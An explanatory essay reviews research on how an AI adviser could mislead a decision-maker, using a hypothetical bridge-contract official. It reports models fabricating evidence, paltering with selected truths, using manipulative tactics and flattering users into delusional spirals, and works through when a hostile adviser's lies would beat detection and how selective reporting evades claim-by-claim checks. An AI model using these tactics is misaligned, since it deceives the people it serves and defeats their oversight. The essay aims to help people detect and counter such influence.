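Costello and colleagues found that even when the model could lie, its most accurate conversations were persuasive. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. People weren't randomly assigned to these conversations, so they may have been about theories with more true facts in their favour. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, or misleading people with true statements, by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side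 by side to imply something false.

Conspiracy theories may be unusually easy to support in this way, because believers have spent decades collecting odd but true details about events like the Kennedy assassination. Nobody has collected such details about the bridge. If the contractor never repaired the joint, there may be no true fact that suggests it did, and the adviser would have to lie about the repair or steer the official away from asking.

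### More lies did not mean more persuasion

The fourth study compared four newer models, all with their usual safeguards and all with permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Tried to promote it | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

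Claude's share of false claims was half of Gemini's, and Claude was at least as persuasive. Similarly, in the earlier *Levers of Political Persuasion* experiments, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Claude and Gemini differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the table what would happen if Claude lied more or Gemini lied less. But nothing in the table suggests that an AI gains much by making most of its claims false, and a few falsehoods may be enough to get most of the benefit.

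GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, which shows that developers can build a capable model that resists requests to mislead. This result is weaker evidence about how a system would behave if misleading people served its own goals.

After the conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI corrected the first one's false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after a conversation with the standard GPT-4o, which supplied fabricated evidence, and fell to 10% after the correction.

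The official could not count on a correction like that, which came immediately from a second AI that had the full transcript and the instructions telling the first to mislead. A rival system in her office would have to discover the deception first. If every claim were true, it could not simply point to a false one and would have to explain what the adviser had left out.

The AI had much less influence on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Grok and Gemini argued for one, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful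 about claims that could embarrass them. The official may be more careful too because she signs the contract, although renewing a bridge contract is far less embarrassing than endorsing a conspiracy theory.

Participants' ratings are poor evidence of whether people liked the misleading AI more. In the first two studies, participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger. But in an analysis that pooled all four studies and left out conversations where the model did not follow its instructions, participants gave higher ratings to the AI that argued against the theory and trusted it more. Costello and colleagues do not explain the conflict.

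In the pooled data, people who trusted AI more changed their views more in whichever direction the AI argued, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. The official probably both trusts AI and uses it often.

### True stories about vaccines

In at least one large case outside the laboratory, misleading stories that nobody had marked as false seem to have done far more harm than false ones. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined experiments on 18,725 people with machine learning to estimate how 13,206 links affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged some links as misinformation. Many others were sceptical of the vaccine but unflagged, such as a *Chicago Tribune* article about the death of a healthy doctor.

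Seeing a flagged link put people off the vaccine more than seeing an unflagged one, but far fewer people saw the flagged links. *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, an article from the infectious disease research centre CIDRAP, reports that unflagged sceptical links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, and flagged links by 0.05 points, a 46-fold difference.

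According to Vaccine Nation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the best predictor of how much a story discouraged people from getting vaccinated was how strongly it suggested that vaccines were a health risk. A report of a single death after vaccination can suggest this without saying anything false, by leaving out how many vaccinated people did not die.

The 46-fold figure reflects how many people saw each kind of link, so it does not apply to the bridge example, where the official sees everything her adviser sends her. The comparison for a single view does apply, and there the falsehoods had the stronger effect. Allen and colleagues also studied stories from many publishers, most of whom may not have meant to mislead anyone. An adviser that chose true stories in order to mislead might be more effective than those publishers were.

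### Manipulative tactics that add little

An adviser that gave up lying could also try emotional pressure. A Google DeepMind study from March 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested this on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a Gemini 3 Pro model that had been told to pursue a hidden goal with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Others talked to the same model, which had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or make up information. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

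In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both models changed people's minds more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. With investments, the manipulative version was better than the other at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their views or getting them to stake their own bonus money. It reversed more people's views than the other version only with supplements, where the other version did no better than the cards.

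Some tactics may even have backfired. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while speaking ill of other people and making participants doubt what was happening around them were associated with more. The politician's AI spoke ill of someone when it accused his longtime adviser. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to fear because it is already failing to persuade the participant.

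The researchers counted manipulative tactics, not false claims, so the study does not measure what lying adds. It suggests that a model with a hidden goal often does not need crude pressure. The results also varied widely by subject and country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the same adviser might not succeed everywhere.

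### When a lie is worth the risk

A hostile adviser who uses only truths is limited by how many of them support its case. Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the contractor's work is sound, and will renew the contract if her estimate reaches 50%. Each favourable inspection report is twice as likely if the work is sound than if it isn't. Four such reports would raise her estimate to 64%, as long as she did not suspect that the adviser had selected them. If the file contains four favourable reports and 20 unfavourable ones, the adviser can show her only the four, without lying. If it contains only two favourable reports, they would raise her estimate to 31%, and the adviser would have to invent two more to get the contract renewed.

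Inventing reports is risky. Suppose the true reports alone give the adviser a 50% chance of getting the contract renewed, and adding two invented reports raises this to 70% if nobody catches them. Suppose also that the official will refuse to renew if someone catches either one before she signs.

| Chance that someone catches each invented report | Chance that neither is caught | Chance of renewal if the adviser lies | If it uses only true reports |
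|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 63% | 50% |
| 10% | 81% | 57% | 50% |
| 20% | 64% | 45% | 50% |

Lying is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about 15% for each report. The real threshold would be lower, because an adviser that is caught also loses the official's trust on every later decision. An omission is easier to excuse, because if the official finds one of the 20 unfavourable reports, the adviser can say that the report seemed out of date.

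The most dangerous adviser would probably use selected truths wherever they were enough, and lie only where no true claim would work and nobody was likely to check, such as about the date of the repair. Costello's results suggest that this mixture could keep most of the persuasive effect of unrestrained lying, though no experiment has tested it directly. Researchers could test it by giving participants the same file and randomly varying whether the AI's summary is fair, selective, or selective with two falsehoods added.

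Checks are useful even when they find no falsehoods. If they make lying too risky, the adviser has to rely on choosing which true facts to present, which is less effective when most of the true evidence contradicts what it wants people to believe.

### What checking each claim would miss

If an adviser misled an official only by choosing which facts to report, an inspector who checked every claim would find no errors except honest mistakes. Passing the inspection might even make matters worse, if the official took it as proof that the adviser's overall picture was fair.

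To catch selective reporting, someone has to compare what the adviser reported with what it could have reported. Suppose the bridge file contains 60 inspection reports, 40 favourable and 20 unfavourable, and the adviser cites 12, all of them favourable. An adviser that picked 12 reports at random would pick only favourable ones about once in 250 times. There might be an innocent explanation, such as that the contractor had improved and the 12 reports were the most recent. But the person checking would know what to ask about, even without having found a false sentence.

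This works only if the inspector can get the file from someone other than the adviser. A rival AI system with the same access could also do the inspector's job, if it were asked to find the adviser's most important omission rather than its first error.

The official can also make selective reporting riskier for the adviser by asking questions that call for a complete answer. If she asks whether the contractor has had good inspections, the adviser can mention three and leave out the bad ones. If she asks for the result of every inspection since 2020 and whether the list is complete, the adviser can hide the bad ones only by lying, and an ordinary fact-checker who finds a missing report can prove the lie.

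Even a complete list can mislead her if the adviser chose the tests, as the prosecutor did. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that leading medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients. Before the adviser sees any data, an office could similarly have its own engineers decide how to inspect the bridge and what result would count as a failure.

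## Whether small changes in belief add up

An adviser that slants its claims could shift the official's view of the bridge decision a little each day until renewing the contract seemed obvious to her. No single claim would matter enough for her to check it. Whether this would work depends on how much of each shift lasts until the next one.

### How small shifts accumulate

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a belief of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns this multiplication into addition, so equally strong pieces of evidence shift the log-odds by equal amounts.

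Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that the contractor's work is sound. The adviser makes 20 claims each working day, and one of them multiplies her odds by 1.05. The first such claim raises her belief from 10% to 10.4%, which is too little to notice. To reach 90%, her log-odds have to rise by 4.39, and each of these claims adds 0.049. That takes about 90 claims, or 18 weeks at one per working day.

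This assumes that she forgets nothing. If 2% of the accumulated shift fades between one day's claim and the next, the daily loss grows as the shift grows. Once the shift is 50 times what a single claim adds, each day's loss cancels that day's gain, and her belief levels off near 56%.

| Share of the shift that fades between claims | Belief after 90 claims | Where belief levels off |
|---|---|---|
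| None | 90% | Never, it approaches 100% |
| 1% | 67% | 94% |
| 2% | 46% | 56% |
| 5% | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 15% | 15% |

The same claims would convince her at a 1% loss per working day but leave her doubtful forever at 5%, so the dispute about gradual drift is mostly about the rate of loss. Nobody has measured that rate for a daily adviser. The persuasion effect that fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over about ten months would have lost a little under 1% per working day if it had faded steadily, which is slow enough for daily claims to take the official past 90%. But the effect was measured only twice, so most of the fading could have happened in the first week, and the participants had only one conversation.

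Drift also needs frequent claims. At the same rate of fading, an adviser that made only ten such claims a year would leave her at about 12%, because a fifth of the shift would disappear before each new claim. Each of the ten placed falsehoods about the bridge therefore has to matter a good deal by itself.

### Ninety claims from one source

An official who suspected her adviser should not treat its claims as 90 separate pieces of evidence. A favourable claim is evidence of the contractor's good work only if she would be less likely to hear it when the work is bad. An adviser that wanted the contract renewed would find something favourable to say every day, whatever the state of the bridge.

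Suppose an honest adviser's daily claim favours the contractor 52.5% of the time if the work is sound and 50% of the time if it isn't, which gives the ratio of 1.05. A slanted adviser's claim favours the contractor every time. If the official starts out thinking there is a 10% chance her adviser is slanted, ten favourable claims in a row should make her 99% sure of it. Her belief that the work is sound should never rise above 11%, but if she treated the claims as independent, it would reach 15% after ten claims and 90% after ninety.

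A subtler adviser would report some bad news too. If 55% of its claims favoured the contractor, compared with 50% for an honest adviser, the official would need about 600 claims about the bridge to have a good chance of noticing. But a slant this mild would need an average of about 1,170 claims to move a trusting official from 10% to 90%, even if the effect of earlier claims never faded. There would therefore be enough evidence to notice the bias about halfway through, provided someone was counting and knew what an honest adviser's figure would be.

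### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Beliefs can also drift without anyone planning it. In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to test whether sycophancy could cause cases like his.

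The simulated user wants to know the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes, and she starts out at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. At 70%, she says "yes" seven times out of ten.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
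3. The chatbot decides what to report. If it is being impartial, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it makes whichever claim will most increase her confidence in the opinion she just voiced, and invents the claim if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot were impartial. Each claim multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other.

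Each conversation lasted 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues classed a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% confident of the false answer, which takes 12 more claims for that answer than against it. They varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 settings.

Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds, and half of the users spiraled when it was always sycophantic. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of what the user believed, caused fewer spirals at every setting. This suggests that the damage came partly from a feedback loop in which the user's opinion shapes the reply and the reply strengthens the opinion.

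Chandra and colleagues point out that the sycophantic chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of either answer. When it was always sycophantic, half of the users became confident of the falsehood and the other half became just as confident of the truth. A hostile adviser, by contrast, would push everyone towards the same answer.

### Why neither accuracy nor warnings remove the effect

To test whether banning false claims would help, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true facts. Spirals became less common, but even 10% sycophancy raised their rate significantly. When the user voices the false answer, a sycophantic chatbot can support it with a true fact in 64% of rounds, because it has two facts to choose from and needs only one that points that way. An impartial chatbot would support it in 40% of rounds. Once the user gets such support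 in more than half of rounds, a user who leans the wrong way tends to move further that way.

Next they gave the user a warning. She knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often hers was sycophantic, which she worked out while trying to answer the question. Spirals became much rarer, but when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to discount it. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is sometimes informative, so she is right to give its replies some weight, but an unlucky run of replies can then mislead her. She could rule this out only by ignoring the chatbot.

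Combining the two remedies did not remove the effect either. Spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot once the chatbot was sycophantic in 20% of rounds. Warned users were more vulnerable to selected truths than to invented claims, probably because selection is harder to detect.

For the warned user, however, the remaining effect is small. Someone who reasons perfectly and correctly understands how her source behaves can't often be 99% sure of something false. Probability theory limits her rate of spirals to about 1%, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. If a billion people used chatbots, that could still be about ten million people, and real users don't reason perfectly. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both continued to spiral after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering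 them.

The simulation also leaves out everything that might weaken a user's false belief. The simulated user forgets nothing, talks to nobody else and never sees the consequences of being wrong, as in the first row of the table on fading. The simulation shows how sycophancy could produce a false belief in a careful person, but not how often it does.

### More confident but no closer to the truth

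Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain why agreement can feel like evidence. A user tells a chatbot her hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with examples of what she would expect to see if she were right. If she treats these as fresh evidence, her reasoning is circular. Let h be a hypothesis, d₀ what she knew beforehand and d₁ the chatbot's example. Then:

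E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The average belief in h after the conversation equals the belief users had before it, where the average is taken over all the hypotheses they might name and the examples they might receive. If 30 of 100 officials think road salt caused the cracks, about 30 will still think so after talking to such a chatbot. But each official becomes surer of her own explanation as the conversation continues.

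Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, then guessed the rule and rated their confidence in each of three rounds. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another set. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" would learn nothing from 8-10-12, but 2-8-14 would show that the guess was wrong.

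| How the chatbot chose the next numbers | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting groups could be due to chance, but the difference between the ordinary chatbot and random numbers is far too large for that. The comparison of confidence is less reliable, because 16.1% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group.

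The task took about five minutes and participants had no stake in the answer. Still, the numbers that fitted people's guesses also obeyed the true rule, so people became more confident of a wrong answer without seeing any false examples.

### Defending answers they never gave

Experiments on "choice blindness" suggest that the official might not notice she had changed her mind, which would make drift harder to resist. In 2005 Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes handed them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

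*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on voters shortly before Sweden's 2010 election. Participants rated 12 issues that divided the two main political blocs. The experimenter secretly covered their answers with a sheet that favoured the other side and asked them to explain some of the ratings. They corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, usually saying that they must have misread the question, and 92% accepted an overall score that put them in the opposing camp. Their voting intentions moved towards that camp by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and one in ten switched sides completely. In a group whose answers nobody had altered, the average shift was 1.7 points.

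Small changes in belief can last for at least a week. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered the survey answers of 140 people, who corrected about half of the alterations. When participants rated the same issues about a week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also given reasons for the altered answers, and a second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. An official who wrote a memo defending a position that wasn't quite hers might similarly end up believing it.

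An Argentine study found no clear effect on voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the Swedish experiment in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential election. Participants missed 60% of the altered answers, but none of the 56 changed how they intended to vote. In an online version that more than 3,000 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their vote, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were also less confident in altered answers than in real ones, even when they raised no objection, so they may have noticed at some level that something was wrong. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the other side's candidates, "at least momentarily".

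People seem to lose track of individual answers easily but hold on to commitments that are part of who they are. The official's view of an expansion joint is more like an individual answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found even less awareness when people judged unfamiliar text. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI-written replies and then had to justify their choice, but in 200 trials the page swapped in the reply they had rejected. They failed to report 91% of these swaps, although 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness.

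All of these experiments changed a view in one step, by misreporting what the person had said. They show that people keep poor track of their past opinions, which would make drift harder to notice, but they don't test drift itself. As a precaution, the official could write down her estimate every month and keep it where the adviser can't edit it, so that she can at least see whether it has moved.

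### Four weeks of conversations with an AI

Few studies have measured people's accuracy over repeated conversations with an AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

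The AI raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But when they judged new items alone right after using it, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in the first session. Almost all of this decline came from failing to recognise fakes. Their accuracy before they used the AI each session fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. So some of the decline seems to wear off between sessions.

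This is weak evidence of lasting harm, because the study was small and each test had only a few items. No group did the same tasks without AI, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the result. The AI was also meant to be truthful, so the study can't show how far a slanted adviser could move people. It does suggest that people who get good advice may not learn to manage without it. An official who hadn't learned to do so would be less able to correct a drift in her beliefs by herself.

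Longer randomised studies have measured outcomes other than the accuracy of people's beliefs. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks, with a follow-up four weeks later. It examined the effects on their social lives.

### How often real conversations distort beliefs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real use, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The research team included people at Anthropic. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. In about one in 2,100 (0.048%), the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such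 as acting on it.

Claude distorted reality most often by agreeing with what the user already believed or by giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely, and rarely by inventing facts. Users usually built on each confirmation, and most of these conversations became more distorted as they went on. This pattern resembles the loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it at least until the conversation ended.

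The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Bridge maintenance is closer to software, which is mildly reassuring. However, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential more often than average, so developers who train on user approval may be rewarding such conversations.

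These figures don't measure how many people's beliefs drift over months. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they could not see whether someone's beliefs had moved a little in each of a hundred conversations. They also could not count users who never revealed a false belief. They therefore consider the second rate a lower bound. The classifiers were imperfect, so some flagged conversations may have been harmless.

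*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users whose chatbots had harmed them psychologically, by their own or their families' account. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The study can't show how common such spirals are, because many participants came from a support group, or whether these chatbots flattered their users more than others do, because it had no comparison group. *DelusionEval* (2026) fed 677 conversation histories from 18 such users to current chatbots and found that they still behaved in ways associated with delusional spirals.

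### What pulls beliefs back

An adviser that talks to the official every day can counter the effect of forgetting on its influence by repeating its claims. Repetition may slow the loss of influence further, because people rate statements they have encountered before as truer.

Direct evidence about the work can change the official's belief much more than any one of the adviser's claims. Suppose she has drifted to 90% confidence that the work is good and then reads an independent inspection whose result is ten times as likely if the work is bad. Her confidence should fall to 47%, which offsets about 47 of the adviser's claims. But a bad joint may take years to fail, and she may never order the inspection if she has come to think it unnecessary.

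Other people can also help less dramatically. If her colleagues' doubts raised the daily loss from 2% to 5%, her belief would level off at 23% instead of 56%. This works only if they get their information elsewhere and she keeps talking to them. Torres followed his chatbot's advice to cut ties with his family, who were the people most likely to disagree with the chatbot.

These forces can be very strong in politics. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which people's party loyalties stayed the same for almost four decades, despite all the campaigning and news coverage they must have seen. So slanted claims don't add up without limit. But the official has no such loyalty to keep her opinion of a contractor from changing.

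Correction works well when someone knows what to correct. A second AI reversed the effect of conspiracy arguments within minutes. *Just the Facts* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, removing one ingredient at a time to see which matter. According to Rani and colleagues, follow-up work on those conversations found that the effect disappeared when the AI tried to persuade people without counterevidence. They also note that a false claim can keep influencing people who have accepted a correction, unless the correction replaces it with another explanation.

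This makes drift harder to correct than a placed falsehood. A rival can expose a lie about a repair by showing the official the unrepaired joint. But if the adviser slanted 90 claims slightly, refuting one of them only lowers her confidence from 90% to 89.6%. The rival would do better to give her a complete account of the bridge's condition than to dispute the claims one by one.

### The missing long-term experiment

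Nobody appears to have had people use an assistant for months that is accurate and useful but leans slightly one way on a single question, then measured their beliefs on that question. That experiment would show how quickly small changes in belief fade, and the calculation of whether they add up depends on that rate.

In an experiment, participants could use an AI assistant for their ordinary work for six months. The test question should have a known answer that few people hold strong views about, such as which of two building materials lasts longer. One group would get a balanced assistant, and a second would get one that agreed with whatever they already thought. A third would get one that made one true but selectively chosen claim each working day in favour of the wrong answer. A fourth would get the third group's assistant plus a monthly conversation with someone who had never used it.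 Participants would agree beforehand that the assistant might mislead them on some harmless subject, and the researchers would correct any false beliefs at the end.

Each month participants would estimate the answer to the question, which would be mixed in with dozens of unrelated ones so that it didn't stand out. They would also try to recall their previous estimate, which would show whether they noticed any change. At the end they would make a choice with real money at stake. If the slanted assistant moved people from 10% to only 23%, and individual estimates varied by about 25 points, about 60 people per group would usually be enough to detect the shift.

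The measurements should continue for several months after the assistant stops mentioning the subject, because it is useful to know how quickly the shift fades. If a fifth of the remaining shift faded each working day, the official could remove nearly nine-tenths of it by not discussing the bridge with the assistant for two weeks before she signed.
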